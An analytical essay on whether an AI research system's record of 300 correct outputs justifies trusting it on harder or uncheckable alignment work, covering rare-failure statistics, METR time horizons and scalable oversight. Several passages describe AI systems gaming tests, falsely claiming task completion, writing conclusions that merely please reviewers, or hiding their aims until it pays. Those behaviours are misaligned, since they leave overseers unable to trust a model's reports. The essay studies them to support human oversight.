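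Tests of AI models have the same limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that near-perfect benchmark scores do not show the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. The less reliable model fails a hundred times as often, yet it would usually get a perfect score on a test of 300 questions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no case of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to about a thousand cases in a million runs.

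### Why the errors that remain are mostly rare ones

Rare errors are also the most likely to remain in a system that people have used and corrected for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini explain this with a simple model in which a computer program starts with a finite number of faults, each causing failures at its own rate. Whenever the program fails, engineers remove the fault responsible. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing one improves the program less.

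Their test data from a command and control system show how quickly the returns diminish. At the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. At the 130th failure, after almost twelve times as much testing (74,364 units), the estimate was 1,054 units, less than four times as long.

Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. An engineer testing a single copy would almost certainly never see a particular one of these faults. But if 5,000 customers each ran a copy continuously, that fault would cause an error about once a year. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and in some large systems engineers eventually reached a point where another repair was as likely to make the program worse as better.

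A hypothetical research system shows the same pattern. Suppose it has ten faults that each spoil one output in 500, and a hundred that each spoil one output in 50,000. Its error rate is then about 2.2%. If the developer finds every error and removes the fault behind it, the error rate falls to about 0.19% after the first 3,000 outputs. After another 3,000 it falls only to about 0.18%, because nearly all the frequent faults are gone and most of the rare ones have not yet caused an error.

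A language model doesn't have separate faults that developers can remove one at a time, and retraining can change many behaviours at once. But developers can only train against failures they have seen, and they see the frequent ones most. They would see fewer of the rare failures even if every check were perfect, so this problem adds to the errors that reviewers miss.

### What an error costs

Even if a system rarely errs, its outputs may be worth checking when an error would do enough damage. Suppose a check takes 5 units of effort, the system errs once in a thousand outputs, and an undetected error does 10,000 units of damage on the same scale. Skipping a check saves 5 units of effort but adds 10,000/1,000 = 10 units of damage on average. The group should therefore keep checking, even though 999 out of 1,000 checks will find nothing. If checks catch only 60% of errors, each one prevents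 6 units of damage on average and is still worth the effort. Checking stops being worthwhile if it catches less than 50% of errors.

A group that skipped the checks would probably never learn that this was a mistake. It would save 1,500 units over 300 outputs, with a 74% chance that nothing would go wrong. In the other 26% of cases, it would end up at least 8,500 units worse off. A group with a clean record and some money saved could easily take this as proof that it had been right.

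The group doesn't know its system's error rate, but it can use Laplace's estimate of a 1/302 chance that the next output is wrong. The table applies that estimate to three kinds of output, using invented damage figures and keeping the price of a check at 5 units. Its results depend on the assumptions that a check catches every error and that the record applies equally to all three kinds.

| Output | Damage if it is wrong | Average loss from skipping the check | Clean outputs needed before skipping pays |
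|---|---|---|---|
| Literature summary for a colleague | 100 | 0.3 | 18 |
| Analysis that later work builds on | 10,000 | 33 | about 2,000 |
| Safety assessment | 1,000,000 | 3,311 | about 200,000 |

The same 300 outputs are more than enough to justify trusting the literature summary but far too few for the safety assessment. A proper check of a safety assessment would cost much more than 5 units, but it would be worth doing even at 500.

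Averages also understate the value of checking when the group could not recover from the damage an error causes. A group that can absorb a loss of 10,000 units may reasonably average its gains and losses over many outputs. But if a wrong safety assessment leads a developer to release a scheming agent, there may be no later outputs to offset the loss.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a similar distinction for companies that use language models. Each use gets its own failure budget, a maximum weighted number of failures per 1,000 requests, so a system that helps decide on loans and an internal search assistant can have different limits even if they run on the same model. A critical failure counts as three and a minor one as a half. Separate budgets are sensible, but with these weights six minor failures count as much as one critical failure. In the table above, a wrong safety assessment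 does as much damage as 10,000 wrong literature summaries. With a range that wide, the group would do better to estimate the damage directly.

### What other fields concluded about very low failure rates

Engineers in other fields have had to decide what to do when a failure would be so serious that no feasible test could show it to be rare enough. Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that exactly met this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, and each one adds to the risk.

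According to Bishop and colleagues, the American and European rules still contain the target, but for faults in software and other complex designs, regulators ask manufacturers for evidence that they followed strict development and verification practices, not for statistical proof. Littlewood and Strigini criticized this solution because following good practice falls far short of demonstrating such a low failure rate.

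Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidance instead barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence looked. A plant that needs a lower risk must use separate protection systems, so that no single program has to be extraordinarily reliable. A research group could likewise arrange its work so that no important conclusion depends on a single unchecked output.

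Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no more dangerous than the average American driver. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles can be enough, but only for someone who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the average driver.

A developer might try to avoid the long test by arguing from the system's design that its error rate must be tiny. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, answer that the argument itself may be wrong, as the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima accidents showed. Suppose an assessor is confident with probability p that the failure rate is at most a low value q, and thinks that it could be as high as Q if the argument is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

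p × q + (1 − p) × Q.

If q is one in a billion, p is 99% and Q is one in a thousand, the result is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Lowering q further would make practically no difference, since nearly all of the risk comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong.

A clean record helps here because it makes the worst values of Q hard to believe. Bishop and colleagues describe an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000. After about 1,000 demands without a failure, the assessor can put the chance of failure on the next demand at no more than one in 10,000, whatever the failure rate is if the one-in-100,000 claim is wrong. For the group's 300 outputs, the same calculation gives a limit of about one in 3,400. If an error causes a loss of 10,000 units, the average loss is then at most about 2.9 units, so a 5-unit check is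 no longer worthwhile. But this change in the decision depends on the 80% confidence, which has to come from something other than the record.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of error

Some methods can reveal more about rare errors than a simple count does. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published one such method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before, such as a new animal species. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

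Suppose the group reads 200 of the system's early drafts and finds nine kinds of error, four of which occur in only one draft each. The estimated chance that the next draft contains a new kind of error is 4/200, or 2%. This is because a draft picked at random from the 200 and read last would have added a new kind of error only if it was one of the four drafts whose error appears in no other draft.

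For the group's 300 finished outputs, the estimate is 0/300, which is as uninformative as the estimated error rate of zero, because the method only works when there are some errors to count. The drafts contain errors, but the system corrects many of them before it delivers an output, so the 2% from the drafts may not hold for finished work.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to help developers decide when to stop testing. Developers can repair the failures they know about, so the main remaining danger is kinds of failure that testing has not yet produced. The method gives an upper bound on the chance of meeting one of these, and the bound stays valid however often the developer recalculates it. With an ordinary 95% bound, a developer who recalculates after every test and stops as soon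 as the bound looks good enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time. On records of real sessions with coding agents, the new bound was tighter than two simpler ones based on Good-Turing.

The basic version assumes that the developer draws the test tasks at random from those the system will meet in use, and can recognise every failure and tell whether it is new. Li and colleagues also extend it to test tasks drawn from a different distribution and to automatic judges that sometimes mislabel failures. None of these versions can improve the group's figures much. If no errors have occurred, every kind of error is still unseen, so the chance of a new kind is the error rate, and no valid 95% bound on that rate can be lower than the 1% the group already has. The method also estimates only how likely an unseen failure is, and a failure that remains unseen could be the most damaging.

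### Forecasting failures from near failures

The group could learn more from a clean record if it also had a measure of how close each output came to going wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this idea to predict failures in deployment from a much smaller test. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so even a request it handled safely in the test has some probability of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measured that probability for each test request and plotted the ten highest values against how rare they were. On a suitable scale, the points lie close to a straight line, and extending the line gives a forecast for requests too rare to appear in the test.

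As an invented example, suppose the riskiest request in a hundred has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, the exponent falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, so the riskiest request in 10,000 has a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer would learn of a considerable risk without having seen a harmful answer.

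When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tested forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as in the test set. The method assumes that the test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and that someone can calculate the probability of failure for each request.

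Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, showed that the forecast can go wrong if the line bends further out or if the test lacks a rare, especially risky kind of request. They tested eleven language models on real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. They propose training the model until its worst failures follow the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 in two artificial settings. This might help a developer, but the group can't retrain the system it uses, and training would produce a different system from the one that earned the record.

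Other researchers alter the model so that it fails more often, count the failures, and then calculate how often the original would fail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri report that saving for a small model. Reichherzer and colleagues estimated rates down to about one in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labelled runs, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

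These results are good, but they apply to narrow tasks. Reichherzer and colleagues used one small model and short pieces of code that a program could mark as secure or insecure. The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. In one of their tests, the altered model produced none of the original's faulty programs, and an estimate based on reweighting its failures was too low by a factor of more than 70. Extrapolating from how the failure rate changed worked much better in that test, but in another it gave an estimate that was too low by a factor of eight.

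The group's main obstacle is scoring the system's answers. When a problem has a definite answer, the group could run the system on it a hundred times and count how often the answers disagree. If the answer changes in three of those runs, it deserves a closer look even if the delivered version was right. But a misconception from training could produce the same wrong answer every time, which would make the problem look safe. For a safety assessment, the group can't reliably mark even one run as right or wrong, so it can't calculate a failure probability from a hundred runs.

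## Judging whether the record carries over to harder problems

The estimates so far are based on the assumption that past and future outputs are exchangeable. That assumption is false if the group gave its system the easier problems first and now wants to start on the ones it put off. In that case, the 1/302 chance of an error in the next output is probably too low, but we can't tell by how much from the record alone.

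### Re-weighting the record by difficulty

The group can sort its problems into levels of difficulty and assume that outputs are exchangeable only within each level. It then estimates an error rate for each level and averages these rates, weighting each by the share of future problems it expects at that level. The specialists should judge difficulty using only what they knew before the system started work. Otherwise they may call a problem easy just because the system solved it.

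In this invented example, most of the 300 problems turn out to be easy. The estimates use Laplace's rule and again assume perfect checks and independent errors.

| Difficulty | Past outputs, all correct | Estimated error rate | 95% upper bound | Share of future outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 20% |
| Medium | 80 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 30% |
| Hard | 20 | 4.5% | 13.9% | 50% |
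| Open problems | 0 | none | none | 0% |

For the new mix, the estimated error rate is

0.2 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 1.2% + 0.5 × 4.5% = 2.7%,

about eight times the 0.33% that the undivided record gave. The system made no errors on hard problems either, and their estimate is higher only because there are so few of them. Part of the increase also comes from splitting the record, since Laplace's rule adds an imaginary wrong output to each level. That alone would raise the estimate for the old mix to about 1%.

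The upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to about 7% because half of the future outputs are hard. In the worst case that still fits the record, the system makes all its errors on hard problems and gets 13.9% of them wrong. To find how many outputs from a new mix a record is equivalent to, the group can divide the number of past outputs at each difficulty level by that level's future share and take the smallest result. Here that is 20 hard outputs divided by 0.5, so the 300 past outputs are equivalent to only 40, and another thousand easy ones wouldn't change that.

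The colleague's case for skipping a check depends on how hard the problem is. If a wrong result wastes sixty days, skipping the check loses an average of 0.3 days on an easy problem and 2.7 days on a hard one, which is almost as much as the three days the check takes.

Re-weighting can't produce an estimate for open problems, because the group has no past outputs at that level. Laplace's rule would give a 50% chance of an error, which is just the mean of its uniform prior. If open problems made up a tenth of future work, they could add anything from zero to ten percentage points to the overall error rate.

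### A constant chance of failure per hour

To estimate an error rate for a difficulty level it has never tried, the group needs a theory of how errors increase with difficulty. The best-studied measure of difficulty is how long a task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, introduced a metric based on this, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

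Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model to connect such figures. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. This is a *constant hazard rate*, and it gives success rates the same form as radioactive decay. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

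2^(−t/H).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes 99% of one-hour tasks should therefore complete about 37% (0.99^100) of 100-hour tasks. We would expect this if a long task consists of many steps that must all succeed and the agent rarely recovers from a mistake.

Suppose the next problem would take a person twenty times as long as a typical past one. If Ord's model of failures also applies to errors, the output is as likely to be correct as twenty typical outputs are to all be correct. The earlier formula for a run of outputs puts that chance at 301/321 (94%), which leaves about a 6% chance of an error.

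### Testing the model on Claude Opus 4.5

If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes for the 50% horizon and 27 minutes for the 80% horizon. Ord's constant hazard rate would predict an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times as long.

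METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected a mistake in its calculations. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists revised figures, which make the same test possible for more models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant hazard | 80% horizon from METR's data (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original figures | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised figures | 4.9 h | 95 min | 49 min (21–105) |
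| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 114 min | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 232 min | 70 min (27–170) |

The original figures for Claude Opus 4.5 exaggerated the mismatch, and with the revised figures the prediction falls inside the interval. But the constant-hazard model predicts too long an 80% horizon in every row. The 2025 METR paper found the same tendency in earlier AI models. Their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them only about three times shorter.

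Ord accepted this in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopts a more general curve in which the chance of success is

2^(−(t/H)^k).

With k = 1, this is the constant-hazard model. With k below 1, the hazard seems to fall as the task goes on. The fitted value of k was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 gives Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, close to the revised figure.

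The change greatly affects extrapolation. An agent that completes 99% of one-hour tasks would complete 85% of 100-hour tasks instead of 37%. For the group's output that is twenty times as long, the chance of an error would fall from about 6% to about 2%.

The constant-hazard model can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on which task length one extrapolates from. Given only that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at 4 hours 49 minutes, it predicts 94% success at 27 minutes, but METR's original figure was 80%. Given only the 80% success at 27 minutes, it predicts 9% at 4 hours 49 minutes, but METR's figure was 50%. The group would be extrapolating from easier work to harder work, so on tasks like METR's the constant-hazard model would make the group too cautious.

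Ord's revised curve is also a weak basis for claims about high reliability. He reports that it fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, but its 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. So the choice between the curves matters most at the low error rates that a clean record is supposed to support.

### How variation between tasks changes the curve

Success rates can fall more slowly than a constant hazard predicts even if every task has a constant hazard, because the hazard can differ between tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose a fifth of tasks suit the agent badly, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and the rest suit it well, with a half-life of 7.5 hours. The agent would then succeed on 80% of 27-minute tasks and 51% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, which almost exactly matches METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Most failures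 on short tasks would come from the unsuitable fifth, and practically all successes on long tasks would come from the rest.

METR's data show that tasks of the same length vary a great deal in how hard they are for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of cases, an AI model's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If task length were all that mattered, the expected figure would be about 60%.

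A 50% success rate can therefore mean that the agent reliably solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. If the group's 300 problems all happened to suit its system, the record would be no evidence of how the system does on problems that don't, and the next harder problem could be one of those.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curve of success against task length can't separate variation between tasks from a hazard that changes within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can separate them under certain assumptions. If the hazard is constant, four runs of one task are as likely to all succeed as a single run of a task four times as long. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the length at which a single run does. Zhao cites a study in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter,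 so the runs agreed with each other more than a constant hazard would predict.

One explanation is that the chance of failure per minute rises as a task goes on, for example because mistakes compound, while variation between tasks hides this in the average. Ord concluded the opposite from the same kind of data. In METR's older data, Zhao's estimates for all five leading models suggest that the chance of failure per minute doesn't steadily fall. In the newer data, this result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people on. The result also depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that the mix of easy and difficult tasks is the same at every length. Settling the question would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include.

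The disagreement is a reason for the group not to assume that the chance of success on a particular problem will fall as slowly as the average. That chance might fall much faster as the problem gets longer.

### How well human time measures difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI systems and compared this with the time people need. Human time predicts difficulty well overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. A system therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. A group that sorted its problems by human time could overestimate how much they vary in difficulty.

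The times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human completion time and used an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a group that wants to know whether its system can handle a forty-hour problem needs to know the horizon itself.

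Problems can also be hard for reasons other than length. METR points out that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems are independent. If the group can split a large output into parts that specialists can check separately, it can compare each part with the record on problems of similar difficulty. Every part still has to be right, and so does the argument that joins them.

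### Recent evidence on long tasks

METR's public figures are least certain where METR would most like to use them. It warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, only 31 of which take 8 hours or longer (METR, 2026). It estimates Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result.

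In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful.

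METR's usual tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that agents inside AI companies handle much shorter tasks than these benchmarks suggest. It reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted.

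OpenAI's September report adds that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A record of correct outputs on long tasks can therefore partly reflect human help. If the group's specialists corrected the system while it worked on the 20 hard problems, those results are poor evidence of how well it will handle hard problems alone. The log should list human help separately for each level of difficulty.

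### What the system does when it is stuck

METR's time horizons measure how often agents succeed, but the error rate depends on how often a system presents a finished result for a problem it can't solve.

Bowkis and colleagues say that this kind of behaviour appears to get worse on harder tasks. For the extreme case, coding tasks made deliberately impossible, they cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's figure that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These are different kinds of misconduct, so the percentages can't be used to rank the two models. They also aren't error rates for ordinary research, because the tasks were impossible. Both companies have since released newer models, which may behave better or worse.

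Harder problems can greatly raise a system's error rate even if the system is no less honest about its failures. Suppose it falsely claims success on 29% of the problems it can't solve, reports the rest as failures, and is right whenever it does solve a problem. If it fails to solve 1 in 100 easy problems, it delivers 99 correct outputs for every 0.29 false ones, an error rate of 0.3%. It would then have about a 42% chance of producing 300 outputs without an error. If it fails to solve 60 in 100 hard problems, it delivers 40 correct outputs and about 17 false ones, an error rate of 30%.

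If the system made false claims on only 5% of the problems it couldn't solve, the error rate on the hard problems would still be 7%. A developer can make a system safer to rely on by training it to admit failure, even if it doesn't solve more problems.

The group's log contains no rejected outputs or abandoned runs, so its 300 successes give no evidence of what the system does when it can't solve a problem. The group could test this by mixing in some problems known to be impossible, such as a false statement to prove or a question the data set can't answer, and counting how often the system says so. Twenty such problems would be enough to detect a system that makes false claims 29% of the time, since it would have only about a one in a thousand chance of making no false claims on any of them.

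### When the record carries over

The group can reasonably rely on the record for harder work if it can measure difficulty before the system starts, if the new problems fall within the range already tried, and if specialists have checked some of the hardest cases in full. The measure of difficulty should also predict errors. If the record has no errors, the group can't test this on finished outputs, but it can check whether early drafts contain more mistakes on problems it rated as hard.

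The number of hard cases to check depends on what the group wants to rule out. If the true error rate on hard problems were 30%, the chance of ten correct outputs in a row would be about 3%. If it were 5%, the chance would be 60%. Ten full checks can therefore reveal a collapse in accuracy but would usually miss a moderate increase in errors. To bring the upper bound for the new mix down from 7% to 2%, the group would need 75 correct hard outputs, 55 more than it has.

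For open problems, the group has almost no relevant track record. It can extrapolate from its existing record to decide which problems to try first, preferably ones only a little harder than those it has already checked, but it should verify the AI's answers in full before relying on them. That is possible only if someone can still tell a right answer from a wrong one.

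## Judging whether the record carries over to problems that cannot be checked

Suppose a developer asks the group whether a new model is safe to deploy, and the group gives the question to its system. The system returns a clear, well-argued assessment, and the specialists find nothing wrong with it. Their approval is little evidence that the assessment is correct, because they would also have found nothing wrong with many mistaken ones. The remaining evidence is the system's record of 300 correct outputs, which were on other kinds of work.

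### Three explanations for one record

A record can favour one explanation over another only if the two predict different records. For two explanations A and B, Bayes' rule says that

odds of A against B after the record = odds before × P(record given A)/P(record given B).

If both make a clean record equally probable, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however long the record becomes. At least three explanations predict the group's record about equally well:

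- The system gets research right, whether or not anyone can check it.
- The system gets checkable research right and is much less reliable on the rest.
- The system produces what reviewers approve. When reviewers can check a result, they approve only correct ones, so the system delivers correct results. Elsewhere it delivers convincing ones.

A system that hid its aims and worked well until it had something to gain would produce the same record too.

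The example below adds the possibility that the system makes mistakes in all kinds of work, which the record can rule out. The error rates and priors are invented, and the group's checks are assumed to catch every error in checkable work.

| Explanation | Error rate on checkable work | Error rate on uncheckable work | Prior | After 300 clean outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets research right | 0.1% | 5% | 20% | 33% |
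| Gets only checkable research right | 0.1% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Produces what reviewers approve | 0.1% | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| Makes mistakes everywhere | 5% | 40% | 40% | practically 0% |

Averaged over the four explanations, the record lowers the chance of an error in the next checkable output from 2.1% to 0.1%, but for an uncheckable output it lowers the chance only from 31% to 25%. All of the improvement for uncheckable outputs comes from ruling out the explanation that the system makes mistakes everywhere, and another 3,000 clean outputs would leave the figure at 25%.

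As with shared errors, a very long clean record could count against the system. Suppose the group thinks the system is either a good researcher that makes a visible mistake once in a thousand outputs, or one that pleases reviewers and never makes a mistake they would notice. If the group starts out thinking the first is twice as likely as the second, then after 3,000 clean outputs it should think the second is about ten times as likely as the first.

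### What makes an alignment judgement hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues identify two kinds of judgement in alignment research that people can't reliably check. One is deciding what a measurement shows about the behaviour that matters. Nobody can safely put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers measure substitutes, or proxies, such as answers to honesty tests, signals inside the model, or the behaviour of weaker models trained to misbehave.

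Suppose the group's system writes an honesty test with 1,000 questions, runs it on the new model, and reports 990 honest answers. The specialists can check the code, the scoring and the count. The system then concludes that the model is unlikely to deceive its users. That inference depends on whether the model recognised the test and whether it would answer the same way if it could gain something by lying. The specialists have opinions on both questions but no way to check them.

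Work that looks checkable can contain such judgements too. When an agent searches for situations in which a model misbehaves, it has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the situations and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Some of the group's 300 outputs may include choices that the specialists accepted because they seemed reasonable, without really testing them. If so, the record contains fewer fully tested outputs than it appears to, even for checkable work.

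The other judgement is the overall conclusion. An assessor has to weigh many results, allow for assumptions they share, notice what is missing, and decide whether the results together are enough to support it. A specialist can't confirm that nothing is missing, though they can usually confirm a gap that somebody points out.

Bowkis and colleagues expect these judgements to become harder to supervise as agents improve, because the agents will design more elaborate experiments and the models they assess will have more ways to misbehave. Once agents also invent the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure would affect every study that used that measure.

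### Why later events correct these errors too late

Scientists have often made bad judgments and later corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory eventually forced physicists to give it up. This kind of correction works well in physics, where experiments can test most claims, and less well in fields such as psychology.

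Researchers working on AI capabilities also correct their mistakes quickly. If a new training method doesn't work, the next model scores badly and they try something else. But an error in a safety assessment may go unnoticed until the developer has deployed an unsafe model, and the first clear sign of the error could be the harm that model causes.

Even errors that would surface on their own may surface too late. If half of the hidden errors surface each year, as assumed earlier, only 16% will have surfaced when a developer deploys three months after an assessment. By then the new model may also be helping to assess its successor.

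### How well people can judge alignment research

Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of this work. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a measurable target, such as a lower rate of some misbehaviour on a benchmark. Normal science, such as biology, needs more judgement about whether an experiment was sound and what it means, but new experiments can settle many disagreements. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, so people have to rely on thinking about the question.

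Whether research counts as normal science depends on the available evidence, so even a very abstract idea can qualify. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but people could test its predictions. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. He is therefore optimistic about automating that part, but much less so about the conceptual part, where he sees weaker consensus and less clear progress.

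He hopes that automated researchers that do the empirical part could then improve the methods for judging the rest. For example, suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They could train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that it would also do well on level 3. But a system that had learned to give answers that look right to people would also succeed on level 2, because people can still tell which answers are right at that level.

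In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that judging research is easier than producing it. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and buyers can compare telephones they could never build. He adds that if people couldn't recognise good alignment research, human research would suffer too, because someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else.

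His main evidence from research was the 77% agreement between NeurIPS reviewing committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the conference's experiments for nearly the opposite conclusion, because a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures can both be true. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, and half of its choices are rejected by the other, they disagree on 25% of all papers and agree on 75%. Two committees choosing at random would already agree on 62.5%. The reviewers' judgement is better than chance, but the 77% figure makes it look more reliable than it is. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right.

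Leike's own exceptions are closer to the group's problem. Buyers of food supplements need laboratory equipment to tell whether a pill contains what its label lists, and many bad products are sold. He also leaves open how much easier judging work is than doing it when there is no feedback from the real world. If reviewers can't run a program because they suspect it contains a hidden trap, rewriting it might be easier than finding the trap. A safety assessment has the same difficulty, since nobody can try out the dangerous case to check the assessment.

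Bowkis and colleagues accept that people judge some fuzzy work well, such as ordinary writing, and that training on human feedback can improve it. They object to extending this conclusion to tasks where human approval is a poor sign of correctness. Developers could train an agent on something easier to mark and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might get better at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent has learned to predict the wrong thing. Developers also can't measure how well the skill carries over unless they can mark the harder task.

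Developers could also split a hard judgement into easier ones, or have two agents argue over it in front of a human judge. Such methods, called *scalable oversight*, help if people judge the parts better than the whole. But experts will still disagree on some parts, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model says about a normal one. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether scalable oversight works for alignment research.

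### Why testing still needs an argument

People might not need to judge the agents' reasoning if they let agents invent alignment methods and accept whichever ones pass experiments that people designed. But according to the *automation collapse* argument, this saves less human work than it seems to.

To rely on a method that passes every experiment, people need a reason to believe that a method which passes is safe, even though agents searched hard for something that would pass. They would need much the same kind of reason for a method that a person had written. Automating the research may make it much faster, but it requires an equally careful safety argument, which people have to write before they start. If they want agents to write the argument instead, they have to check the agents' reasoning, which is the task they hoped to avoid.

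Likewise, the group's 300 passed checks bear on the safety assessment only if there is a reason why those who pass such checks tend to judge safety well too, and passing another check doesn't provide that reason.

A more practical view is that people can delegate safely without first proving the system is aligned, as long as they set the conditions under which they use its work. In Leike's version, the system only needs to be aligned enough for a narrow task. It does not need internet access, lasting memory, long-term goals of its own or permission to run arbitrary code.

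This is a sensible way to limit the damage a system can do directly, but it doesn't make the system's judgements correct. Only Leike's rule of discarding whatever people can't rigorously evaluate protects people from wrong conclusions, and under that rule the group would discard the safety assessment. The limits have also become harder to keep. The research agents that Anthropic tested in August 2026 searched the web, wrote and ran training programs, and kept notes from one session to the next.

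### Agents that improved a measurable score

Two experiments with such agents show how far a good result on a measurable task carries over to other problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model guided only by a weaker model's answers. The weaker model stands in for people who have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

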